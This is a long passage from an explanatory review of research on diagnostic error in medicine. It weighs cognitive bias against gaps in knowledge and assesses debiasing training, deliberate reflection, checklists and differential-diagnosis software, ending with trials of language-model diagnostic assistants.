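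Croskerry and Campbell found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. In one, a doctor didn't consider kidney stones in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, because the doctor didn't know that people with Crohn's often get them. They conclude that doctors far more often have the knowledge but fail to apply it. They argue that being unfamiliar with a disease is a different problem from knowing it in detail and failing to consider it.

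Their count of premature closures depends on the definition. They list "search satisficing", which means ending a search once something is found, as a separate bias that occurred in nine cases. But Croskerry also co-wrote the 2024 hospital guide, in which Graber and colleagues treat search satisficing as another name for premature closure. Under that definition, closure occurred in between 10 and 19 of the same 30 cases, or between a third and almost two-thirds.

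All 30 cases were failures, and the reviewers were looking for biases. In the hindsight experiment, physicians found about half as many biases when the diagnosis seemed right as when it seemed wrong. If the same ratio applied here, the reviewers would still have found about 85 biases, rather than 168, if all 30 diagnoses had been correct.

Croskerry and Campbell reply that hindsight is not the same as hindsight bias, since people learn from experience by looking back, and a careful reviewer with the relevant facts can do so without much distortion. They also interviewed the doctors, which the reviewers of written cases couldn't do. They concede that every bias they identified is only "probable", but expect the published definitions to match the behaviour reasonably well. The near-zero agreement among people who knew those definitions counts against that expectation. Interviews don't remove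 hindsight, since the doctors knew by then that they had been wrong.

Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that errors come from a lack of access to the right knowledge, not from faulty processing. Pelaccia and colleagues, who include Norman and Sherbino, also blame knowledge rather than thought processes. They argue against the popular theory that fast, intuitive thinking makes the mistakes and slow, analytical thinking corrects them. If that theory were right, doctors should do better with more time, but they describe two studies that suggest otherwise. In one, doctors saw heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 0.175 seconds and one second and judged whether they were normal. Accuracy was about 70% to 83%, and longer viewing improved it only a little. In the other, doctors had between 1 and 20 seconds to make a diagnosis. Overall accuracy hardly changed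 between 5 and 20 seconds, because the extra time brought more false alarms as well as slightly more correct detections. These studies are useful evidence about quick judgements, but less useful for a case like the brain tumour, in which the doctors had months to reconsider.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by knowledge. Pelaccia and colleagues include the experience that brings a disease to mind at the right moment, as well as facts from textbooks. In the 1984 study of children's heart disease, some participants could describe the right disease in an interview but had not thought of it during the case. Croskerry and Campbell would say these participants had the knowledge and failed to use it, while Norman would say they lacked access to it. Both descriptions fit the same event, so a survey of errors can't show which is right.

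### A misleading detail

The two sides also make different predictions, and the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues suggests how to test them. The 58 medical students diagnosed 12 cases, some of which included a detail that pointed to the wrong disease. For instance, in the case of a lawyer with cirrhosis of the liver, the misleading detail was that he had had prostate cancer five years before.

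| Misleading detail | Average accuracy | Chose the disease it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% |
| At the end | 17% | 30% |
| At the beginning | 11% | 33% |

The detail clearly misled students, who got about 89% of the cases wrong when it came first and about 73% wrong without it. Roughly four-fifths of their errors would therefore probably have occurred anyway. Lack of knowledge is the obvious explanation for most of these, since the students had not yet begun their clinical training. Experienced doctors would make fewer errors of that kind, so misleading details might account for a higher proportion of theirs.

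In the 2026 article, Norman doubts that even the extra errors show bias, because the students responded sensibly to a detail they had no way of knowing was misleading. A history of prostate cancer does make a recurrence more likely, so a calculation with Bayes's theorem would also move towards the wrong diagnosis. Norman used an AI system to model this calculation for the lawyer's case and found that it did.

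The calculation would give the same answer wherever the detail appeared, so a difference in accuracy between early and late details would be evidence of bias. Accuracy was lower when the detail came early, but not significantly, and Norman considers the effect small. But with only 58 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

An experiment by Nurek and colleagues gives better evidence that bias exists. 85 family doctors rated the same findings twice, and they rated them as less supportive of a diagnosis when they already favoured its rival. A gap in knowledge can't easily explain why the same doctor's ratings changed. But the experiment measured only ratings, so it doesn't show how many patients get a wrong diagnosis as a result.

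Researchers can also test doctors' knowledge before trying to mislead them. If biases work regardless of knowledge, a misleading detail should fool doctors who know the diseases well as often as those who don't. Al Essa and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, the effect did not appear in physicians who knew enough about the diseases, especially the findings that distinguish similar diseases. This suggests that both sides are partly right, and that a misleading detail starts the error mainly when the doctor lacks the knowledge to recognize it as misleading. It would also mean that asking whether bias or ignorance caused an error is sometimes the wrong question, because removing either would have prevented it.

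Real cases need a different method. After an error, a reviewer could ask the doctor to describe the missed disease and say which findings would have revealed it. A doctor who can't do this has a knowledge gap by any definition. If the doctor can, the reviewer could compare them with colleagues who know the same facts but have seen more patients with the disease. If those colleagues seldom miss it, the doctor probably lacked experience, as Norman's side would predict. If they miss it just as often when the early findings are misleading, bias is the better explanation.

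Reviewers would also need to judge the reasoning without knowing the outcome, and to include patients whose diagnoses were right. Graber and colleagues recommend pairing a missed diagnosis with a similar case that a doctor diagnosed quickly and correctly. To prevent premature closure, Newman-Toker suggests that doctors record how certain they are of each diagnosis when they make it. These records would also let researchers see who had stopped doubting a diagnosis before anyone knew whether it was right.

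Croskerry's view also implies that doctors who learn to recognise their biases should make fewer errors, while Norman's implies that learning about diseases would help them more. Researchers have run trials of both kinds of teaching.

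## Does teaching clinicians to think differently reduce these errors?

Training clinicians to think differently reduces diagnostic errors slightly at best, and nearly all the evidence comes from written cases. Reconsidering a difficult case in a structured way seems to help, as does learning which findings separate similar diseases. Warning doctors about bias or telling them to slow down has mostly made no difference.

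### Telling students to wait

If early hypotheses mislead doctors, the simplest remedy would be to form them later. In the 1973 experiment on thinking aloud, Sprafka also gave the thirty medical students different advice about when to form hypotheses. Sprafka told ten to form them as early as possible and to speculate from little information. Another ten were told to wait until they had most or all of the data, and were warned that early conclusions could bias their work. The remaining ten received no advice about timing. All thirty solved three problems on paper by choosing questions and tests from a numbered list, and the experimenter handed them each result on a card.

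The advice had no significant effect on how thoroughly or efficiently the students gathered information, how many hypotheses they formed or how accurate their diagnoses were. With ten students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A more basic problem is that the advice barely changed when the students formed their first hypothesis. Students told to start early had a hypothesis as soon as they had read the introduction in 26 of their group's 30 problems, compared with 25 for those told to wait and 24 for those given no advice. The experiment therefore shows that telling students to withhold judgement doesn't make them do it, but it can't show whether withholding judgement would help.

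On one problem, a sudden abdominal illness, ten students started late. Their diagnoses were about as accurate as everyone else's, but the group was small and the students weren't randomly assigned to start late.

Another problem, about a pale and lethargic child, suggests that it may matter more when students make up their minds. The ten students who scored well on it thought of their final diagnosis about two-thirds of the way through, on average, and for eight of them it was the last hypothesis they formed. The four low scorers who dropped the right diagnosis had thought of it almost immediately, with hardly any evidence for it. Sprafka suggests that delaying the decision may help, even though nearly everyone forms hypotheses early. But a student who knew more about blood diseases might have been better both at thinking of the diagnosis and at keeping it.

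### Rules for catching a bias

Later remedies let doctors form hypotheses early but were meant to make them question those hypotheses. Croskerry proposed teaching "cognitive forcing strategies", which are rules that make a doctor look for an alternative in situations where a particular bias is likely. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray might always search for a second.

Sherbino and colleagues tested this kind of training in 2014 on senior medical students working in emergency medicine. Some students learned the strategies through example cases and others didn't, but the two groups had similar error rates when they then diagnosed written cases. Pelaccia and colleagues, who describe the trial, say that other tests of such strategies have also failed, whatever the specialty or level of training. Two of these reviewers, Sherbino and Norman, are among those who attribute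 most errors to missing knowledge, so they are not neutral judges. But Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, likewise conclude that courses have made doctors more aware of biases without reducing their errors.

Some teachers are more hopeful. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new residents, Ginsburg (2025) calls the research mixed but says it tends to show a benefit on a variety of measures. The choice of measure makes a big difference. *The Misdiagnosis Tracker* describes a course in which students studied diagnostic errors, and their average self-rated confidence in recognising bias rose from 2.9 to 4.5. But students who feel able to recognise bias may not be, since members of a society devoted to better diagnosis hardly agreed at all on which biases a case contained in the experiment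 on hindsight.

Chew and colleagues did measure performance, in an experiment that *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites in favour of teaching about bias. They gave final-year medical students five cases with common biases built in. Students who had learned about biases and how to counter them did significantly better than a comparison group. However, the researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, and cases built around particular biases favour students who have studied those biases.

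A warning about bias can fail at several points. The doctor has to notice that a case is risky, although a misleading case may feel like an ordinary one. The doctor must then remember the warning, think of another diagnosis and know which finding would distinguish it from the favoured one. Training in bias helps mainly with noticing and remembering. In the study of children's heart disease, four participants saw the problem with their diagnosis without such training but still kept the diagnosis.

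Training might work better if it matched the remedy to the bias, as *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* proposed in 2026. The paper recommends delaying the final decision or considering several starting hypotheses to counter anchoring, and deliberately looking for contrary evidence to counter confirmation bias. But a doctor would first have to know which bias was affecting the diagnosis, and that is hard to tell even afterwards.

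### Slowing down

Doctors are also often told to slow down so that they can catch their intuitive mistakes by thinking analytically. In a trial published in 2014, Norman and colleagues asked some residents to diagnose written cases as quickly as they could and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer but was no more accurate. Pelaccia and colleagues report that several other studies gave doctors extra time to encourage them to analyse the case, and also found no improvement.

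They add that quick diagnoses tend to be more accurate. That would be true even if speed had no effect, because doctors recognise easy cases quickly and usually get them right, while hard cases take longer and doctors get them wrong more often. The trials are better evidence of whether speed matters because they changed the doctor's pace and kept the cases the same.

Telling doctors to slow down probably failed partly because the instruction doesn't specify how to use the extra time. A doctor could spend it rereading the findings that support the first diagnosis, or collecting new findings and underrating any that favour a different one.

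### Deliberate reflection

In the version of deliberate reflection that Mamede, Schmidt and their colleagues use, the doctor writes down a first diagnosis and then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any findings that should be present but aren't. The doctor then makes the same lists for each alternative and judges how likely each diagnosis is. A doctor who used this method on the boy with the missing heart click would have to write down that the click was missing, but would still need to think of the right disease.

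In 2010 the group tested whether reflection could undo availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. Residents judged the diagnoses in a set of cases, then diagnosed new cases, some of which looked like the earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they reflected on their diagnoses. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, the average score rose from 2.03 to 2.31 among first-year residents and from 1.55 to 2.03 among second-years. Part of this gain may have come from having a second try at the same cases. In an editorial, the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong also objected that the researchers had not considered how much extra time reflection takes.

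*From Classroom to Clinic* describes an experiment suggesting that reflection does not do harm by merely making doctors doubt whatever they believed or had heard. In it, 79 third-year residents diagnosed written cases that came with a diagnosis from a referring doctor. When the referral was misleading, reflection reduced the share of residents who accepted it from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the referral was correct, residents who reflected were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 49.1% for those who didn't.

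Mamede and Schmidt had found earlier that reflection helped with complex cases but not simple ones. An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose reflection leads doctors to correct 20% of their wrong diagnoses and abandon 2% of their right ones.

| | 1,000 easy cases | 1,000 difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 950 | 400 |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 10 | 120 |
| Right diagnoses abandoned | 19 | 8 |
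| Right after reflection | 941 | 512 |

The doctors reflect equally well in both columns. In the easy cases, they have few errors to correct and many right answers that they could change to wrong ones, so they end up with slightly fewer right answers.

The example assumes that doctors can correct the same share of their errors however hard the case is. But a case may be difficult because the doctor doesn't know the disease, and then reflection won't produce the answer. Reflection should help most when the doctor knows the right disease but started with another. Reflecting only on difficult cases would save time, but doctors can't always identify them, because a case with a convincing wrong answer may seem easy.

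### Learning to tell similar diseases apart

In the 2020 trial, Mamede and colleagues used reflection to teach doctors about diseases in advance, so that they would not need a special procedure for each new case. The researchers randomly assigned 91 second-year residents in eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to spend a two-hour session practising on cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents diagnosed each case and compared several possible diagnoses in a table. They underlined the findings that diseases shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and listed those that best separated the diseases. They then compared their answers with tables that four experts had filled in, and marked the distinguishing findings they had overlooked.

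A week later, the researchers tried to mislead the residents. Each resident judged the diagnoses in a few cases, including one case of either viral hepatitis, which can cause jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which can cause chronic diarrhoea. All the residents then diagnosed the same six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but none of the patients had either disease. A resident who had just read about hepatitis might therefore mistake another liver problem for it. The table gives the average score per case, where 1 is a correct diagnosis and 0.5 is a partly correct one.

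| | Had just seen a similar-looking disease | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had practised on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had practised on the other group of diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Among residents who had just seen a similar-looking disease, those who had practised on the relevant group scored 0.16 higher. They also gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.30 times in three cases, compared with 0.60 for the others. Mamede and colleagues conclude that practice protected residents against the bias.

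The trial shows that practice helped, but it is less clear that it protected residents specifically against bias. If it did, practice should have raised scores more when residents had just seen a misleading case. The gain was larger after a misleading case (0.16 compared with 0.05), but the difference could easily be due to chance. In this design, testing that difference amounts to comparing the overall scores of residents whose misleading case matched their practice (0.38) with those of residents whose case didn't (0.33), and the researchers found no significant difference.

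The researchers also report that residents who hadn't practised on the relevant diseases scored much worse after a misleading case, 0.24 compared with 0.41. But the 0.41 comes from cases of diseases those residents had practised on, so the comparison combines the harm from the misleading case with the benefit of practice. Comparing only scores from residents who hadn't practised on the diseases in question gives a smaller drop, from 0.36 to 0.24.

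It is also uncertain which part of the exercise helped. The residents may have learned the distinguishing findings, or the diseases may have come to mind more easily because the residents had worked on them a week before. To separate these explanations, the trial would have needed another group that read the same cases without comparing the diseases.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, from the same year, looks more directly at the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Sixty-two residents in Rotterdam went through a similar procedure, in which four of eight cases resembled diseases they had just seen. The researchers then tested the residents' knowledge by showing them the name of a disease followed by 24 findings, one at a time. The residents had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. The researchers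 split them into two equal groups by how well they did on the distinguishing findings.

On the four cases where a misleading diagnosis was fresh in their minds, residents with less knowledge gave that diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 times for those with more. On the other four cases, the groups hardly differed (0.61 and 0.52). Here the effect of knowledge did depend significantly on whether the residents had just seen a misleading case, which fits the idea that knowledge protects against bias. But the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so the residents who knew more may have differed in other ways, although the two groups reported similar experience.

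The two groups spent almost the same time on the cases that might mislead them, averaging about 79 and 80 seconds, so better knowledge didn't work by making residents think for longer. Across both groups, residents spent about four seconds more on these cases than on the others, although no one had warned them about bias. The researchers suggest that both groups struggled against the misleading diagnosis, but that success depended on knowing the critical findings.

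Likelihood ratios help explain why distinguishing findings matter so much. Coeliac disease can look like inflammatory bowel disease, and signs about equally common in both are weak evidence for one over the other. A finding that separates the two can change the doctor's mind, but only if the doctor knows that it separates them. The doctor doesn't have to suspect a bias first, because the finding itself is a reason to reconsider.

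Doctors can learn to tell similar diseases apart by studying them together. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hatala and colleagues taught students to read heart tracings. Students who practised on a mixture of diagnoses were about 50% more accurate on a new test than students who didn't. With mixed practice, students have to decide which diagnosis fits each tracing, which they don't have to do when they know a run of examples all show the same disease.

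However, this kind of learning applies only to the diseases studied. Practising on causes of jaundice would probably not help doctors diagnose a rash, whereas a general cure for bias, if one existed, would help with both. Mamede and colleagues tested the effect only after one week, and they expect that doctors would need to repeat the exercise for the effect to last. Even with practice, the residents still made many errors, with an average score of only about 0.4, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

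### Checklists and pauses

Doctors may forget at work a good habit they learned in a classroom. Checklists remind them of it at the right moment. General checklists ask doctors to examine their thinking without suggesting particular diseases. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes one by Graber and colleagues, which includes ten questions meant to identify situations with a high risk of error. At a meeting of American internists in 2025, the physician Melissa McNeil recommended three questions: "What fits? What doesn't fit? What's missing?" These are a short form of deliberate reflection. McNeil uses them to decide when to switch from intuition to analysis, according to I.M. Matters' *Optimizing clinical reasoning during the diagnostic process* (2025).

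Trials of checklists have had mixed results. Pelaccia and colleagues report that checklists aimed at bias did not improve the reading of heart tracings. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 systematic review, covers four studies of checklists. Two Canadian cardiology studies found that doctors became more accurate with a checklist. Experts used it to verify their diagnoses in one study, and doctors used it to review a heart examination in the other. A third study found no difference between a symptom checklist and usual care. In the fourth, from emergency medicine, the researchers thought their checklist could prevent errors because it included additional possible diagnoses, which is different from advice about how to think.

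A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a doctor or team reconsiders the diagnosis. In 2026, *Effects of reflection-through-action on collaborative clinical reasoning skills* tested structured pauses on teams of dental students in simulated emergencies. The pauses made no significant difference to the usual measures of learning. Teams that had paused connected planning with action more often in a later simulation, but that doesn't show their diagnoses were better.

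A pause may be more useful when something has gone wrong, because the doctor then has new evidence to consider. A doctor who pauses at a fixed time may only go over the old evidence again. The speakers at the internists' meeting advised doctors to reconsider when a patient doesn't progress as expected, returns to hospital, or has findings that don't fit the diagnosis. The woman with tuberculosis met this description.

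### The average effect

Most of these experiments are small, so it helps to combine them. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 studies with 2,732 participants. The tools improved diagnosis by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). A typical participant with a tool would therefore do better than about 58% of those without one, compared with 50% if the tools had no effect. The researchers found no significant differences between subgroups, so the analysis doesn't identify a best kind of tool.

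A newer and larger analysis, which isn't limited to medicine, points to an effect of about the same size. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 trials whose results they could combine, the average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations. But the trials mostly measured whether students committed a bias on a set task, which is easier to change than the accuracy of a diagnosis. Every trial also had an unclear or high risk of skewed results because of its design or reporting. Swaryandini and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether the training improves decisions outside the classroom.

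Reviews that don't calculate an average effect disagree about whether these interventions work. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, viewed both cognitive forcing and guided reflection favourably. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018) judged most of the interventions it reviewed effective. But *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (2026) describes many current methods as having little or no effect on accuracy.

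Part of the disagreement may come from counting guidance during a case together with training beforehand. Mamede and colleagues point out that, before their own trial, all the successful methods had guided doctors while they worked on a case, and training beforehand had not reduced errors. If that is right, a review will look more favourable if it includes more experiments in which doctors are given a procedure to follow. But a hospital can't assume that doctors will follow the same procedure on a busy night when nobody asks them to.

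Researchers have seldom tested any of this on real patients. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 overview, notes that studies of how doctors think have mainly used experiments or simulations. A written case supplies all the findings, while a doctor with a patient has to know what to ask. Mamede and colleagues argue that this probably makes bias more harmful in practice. By the same reasoning, knowing which findings distinguish one diagnosis from another might help more with a real patient than on paper, because it tells the doctor which questions to ask. Reflection might help less, since a doctor can't weigh a finding that nobody has looked for.

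## Does giving clinicians a list of possible diagnoses help?

Doctors diagnose simulated patients slightly more accurately if they see a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, provided the right diagnosis is on the list. In a large trial with real emergency patients, a program that produced such lists made no measurable difference. Language models can now suggest diagnoses while the patient is still talking. This has helped doctors in some trials, but a model's wrong suggestions can mislead them.

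### Suggestions before the first question

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested whether a doctor's first list of possible diagnoses affects the final diagnosis. They had 297 family doctors in England each diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short introduction to each patient on a screen and then asked questions by telephone, and a researcher sent the answers to the screen. Each patient had one correct diagnosis, but a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had ovarian cancer, which a doctor could mistake for irritable bowel syndrome.

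The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to three groups. The control group had no help. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses right after the introduction. A diagnostic program called DXplain generated the list from only the patient's background and main complaint, and two family doctors checked the list. It had an average of 17 diagnoses in random order, always included the right one, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late group first investigated the patient and gave a diagnosis. These doctors then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer.

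The control group was right 63% of the time, the early group 69% and the late group 65%. Only the early group did significantly better than the control group. The early list helped about equally with easy and difficult cases, and the researchers found no sign that it made doctors ask more questions or take longer.

Kostopoulou and colleagues had expected late help to work less well, because by then the doctor's hypotheses have influenced which findings the program receives, and the doctor may be less open to other ideas. The results fit this account only loosely, because the researchers report no direct test of the early list against the late one, and chance could explain the difference of four percentage points.

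The trial is a better guide to the importance of the first list than the 1982 figures, in which accuracy was 96% when that list included the right diagnosis and 14% when it didn't. If the list alone caused that gap, showing every doctor the right diagnosis at the start should have raised accuracy to nearly 96%. Instead it rose to 69%, leaving about five-sixths of the errors. But a doctor can skim past a disease's name among 16 others without ever treating it as a real possibility, so the trial probably understates how much a doctor's own first list matters.

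The simulation in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* was more realistic. In a mock consulting room, 34 London family doctors each saw six actors playing patients. On another day they saw six more, using a program that listed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses as soon as the doctor entered the main complaint. The doctors diagnosed correctly in 49.5% of consultations without the program and 58.3% with it. However, the program also reordered the diagnoses as the doctor entered findings, and showed a disease's symptoms and signs when the doctor clicked on it.

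The session with the program always came second, so the doctors may have improved with practice. The researchers found no significant trend of improvement within each session and concluded that the program alone was responsible for the gain. This conclusion is too strong, because their estimate is too uncertain to show whether practice helped. In the first session, their best estimate was that the odds of a right diagnosis rose by 10% with each patient. Over six patients, that would raise the odds by 77%, which is more than the 41% they attribute to the program. The randomised trial didn't have this problem, and its gain was only slightly smaller.

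### How an early list might work

In three experiments, Kourtidis and colleagues found little sign that a list of possible diagnoses makes doctors less sure of their first idea, which is one way it might help. In the first, 194 family doctors gave an initial diagnosis for each of two patients, saw a list for one of them, and then read ambiguous findings about both. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with a list and 47% without, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, the experiment with nearly uninformative findings, doctors rated the findings as more supportive of their own diagnosis when they had seen a list, by about 0.4 points out of 10.

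The researchers suspected that doctors looked for their own diagnosis on the list and felt reassured when they found it, so they repeated the experiment with new doctors and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among doctors who had started with that diagnosis, 18.9% changed it, compared with 9.4% when it was on the list. But 18% of doctors with no list had changed it too, so the edited list was no better than having no list.

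These results do not necessarily conflict with the 2014 trial, because the doctors in these experiments had to write down a diagnosis before they saw the list. In that respect they were more like the late group in 2014, whom the list did not help much either. Kourtidis and colleagues accept that stating a diagnosis may have made doctors less willing to change it. They also point out that their doctors could request at most seven further findings, whereas those in the original trials asked an average of 19 questions.

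An early list may help by changing which questions doctors ask, even if it doesn't change how many. Kourtidis and colleagues describe an analysis of the doctors' notes from the simulation with actors. Doctors mostly recorded findings related to their final diagnosis when they worked without the program, but also recorded findings relevant to other diseases when they used it.

This would also help explain why *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite result on timing. The researchers gave 16 difficult written cases to 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising doctors. Participants used Isabel, a program that turns a few typed symptoms into a list of diagnoses, either early, after reading the main complaint, or late, after reading the whole case. Early use added more diagnoses to their lists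 (2.3 compared with 0.9). But late users had the right diagnosis on 21% of their lists before using Isabel and 30% by the end, compared with 25% by the end for early users.

Clinicians working from a written case can't use an early list to ask better questions. The late users could also enter more symptoms into Isabel, while the late list in the 2014 trial was only a shortened version of the early one. Some of the late users' gain may have come from taking a second look at the case. The 2014 result is probably the better guide for real patients.

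### When the right diagnosis isn't on the list

People can also write these lists themselves, without a computer. In 2011, Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed checklists of the possible causes of a particular complaint, such as breathlessness, because they considered failure to think of the diagnosis the most common cause of diagnostic error. A checklist saves the doctor from having to remember the possible causes, but whoever writes it may leave some out.

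Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 diagnostic tests. One group had no help, a second had to list and rank every diagnosis they considered, and a third had the same instruction plus a checklist of 17 diagnoses. The checklist included the right answer for three of the six patients, and the researchers warned this group that the right diagnosis might be missing.

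| | Student thought of the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis was right | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | not recorded | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction only | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Checklist without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The checklist helped students a great deal when it contained the right diagnosis. When it didn't, students did slightly worse than those with no help, though the difference was not significant. They were also more confident than students with no help, even though they were no more accurate.

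The experiment also gives unusually direct evidence that thinking of a diagnosis matters. Compared with the instruction alone, the complete checklist raised the share of cases in which students thought of the right diagnosis by 20 percentage points, and the share they diagnosed correctly by 22 points. It seems that when the checklist made a student think of the right diagnosis, the student nearly always chose it. The effect would probably be weaker in a garden-path case, because the patients in this experiment had typical symptoms, which made the right diagnosis relatively easy to confirm once a student had thought of it.

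We can also use the table to estimate how complete a checklist needs to be. If students get 75% of cases right when the checklist contains the answer and 43% when it doesn't, a checklist that contains the answer half the time would give an accuracy of 59%, still better than 49%. Accuracy would fall to 49% if the checklist contained the answer only about 19% of the time. Diagnostic programs can exceed that 19%. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (2022), Isabel and a rival program recognised the experts' diagnosis in about half of the test cases.

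This estimate treats omissions as random, but they probably aren't. People who write checklists tend to include common and dangerous diseases and leave out rare ones, which doctors are also least likely to think of on their own. The list may therefore be incomplete for the patients who most need it.

It is also unclear whether checklists help with easy cases. Kämmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which a checklist of diagnoses helped only with difficult cases, but in their own experiment the benefit was not limited to difficult cases.

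### Diagnostic software in hospitals

Researchers have been building diagnostic programs since the 1970s, but doctors have seldom used them. According to Sibbald and colleagues, the older systems required training and a lot of typing, and took an average of 22 to 240 minutes to use. The benefit was small. In a 1999 evaluation that Kostopoulou and colleagues describe, 144 internists listed the right diagnosis for 46.4% of difficult cases without a program and 50.8% with one.

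Isabel takes only about a minute and a half to three minutes to use, yet in one trial junior doctors at a children's clinic consulted it only about 2% of the time. Lack of time therefore doesn't fully explain the low use. A doctor has to suspect that the current idea could be wrong before asking a program for others, and a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early doesn't. That is partly why Kostopoulou and colleagues want the list to appear automatically.

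Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, avoided the problem by making Isabel compulsory. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without it. The trial included 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which have many possible causes. In the periods with Isabel, nurses reminded the doctors, who used it for all but 40 of the 559 patients.

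The researchers counted signs that a diagnosis might have been poor, such as a changed diagnosis, unscheduled medical care or death within two weeks. At least one of these signs appeared in 18% of patients, both with and without Isabel.

Doctors may have consulted Isabel too late for it to help. They used it after taking the history and examining the patient, by which time they would normally have formed their hypotheses. They also seem to have made little use of its suggestions, since they recorded no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of patients when they had Isabel and 78% when they didn't. In both periods, a senior doctor discussed every patient with the junior one, which may have left less for Isabel to add.

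But the trial was too small to detect a benefit of the size seen in simulations. Specialists reviewed a sample of the patients who had one of these signs and found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in only 54%, which would be about 10% of all patients in the trial. The early list in the 2014 trial prevented about a sixth of errors. Preventing a sixth of these missed opportunities would lower the 18% by less than two percentage points, and Hautz and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a drop of five points.

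### Extra tests and false alarms

The studies have found little evidence that doctors order more tests when they consider more diseases. In the simulation with actors, family doctors ordered an average of 2.8 tests per patient with the program and 2.5 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with as many as 1.2 extra tests per patient. In the Swiss hospitals, costs were about the same with and without Isabel. The Berlin students with a checklist didn't order more tests, but they spent 30% to 45% longer on each case than students with no help.

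*Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006) measured changes in diagnoses and tests. Its 76 participants, who ranged from students to senior doctors, made a plan for each simulated case and could revise it after consulting Isabel. In 751 attempts, they added an important diagnosis 94 times and an inappropriate test only 7 times. They also added 86 important tests but dropped 64 other important ones they had planned, so a new hypothesis can lead clinicians to abandon good ideas as well as add them.

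False alarms are harder to study. A list of diseases might lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis of a common condition for something rarer. The 2014 trial could hardly have detected this, because the right diagnosis was always less common than the main alternative, so a list that just made doctors favour rarer diseases would have looked helpful.

In ordinary practice, the common disease is usually the right answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the less common disease, and a list helps doctors correctly diagnose 6% more of them, or three patients. If the list also misleads doctors about 1% of the other 950, it will cause nine or ten wrong diagnoses. It might still be worthwhile if the three had cancer and the others only needed an extra scan, but overall accuracy would fall. The 1% is invented, and measuring the true figure would require a trial with a realistic mix of patients.

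The Swiss trial did have real patients, and 10% of those diagnosed with the help of Isabel needed unscheduled care within a week, compared with 7% of the others. This could be a sign of harm, but it may well be chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes and the difference was not significant after three days or two weeks.

### Language models as the source of the list

Language models make diagnostic software much easier to use, because a doctor can describe the patient in ordinary sentences. But the early results were disappointing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The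 model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so those with access to it did not benefit from much of what it could do. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

Later systems offer suggestions without being asked. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that listens to the consultation and displays possible diagnoses and further questions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using the assistant or not at random, and submitted up to three diagnoses for each. After statistical adjustment, the right diagnosis was among them 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The doctor's first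 choice was right 47.8% of the time without it and 57% with it, a difference that was not significant. Doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, though they could in practice, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

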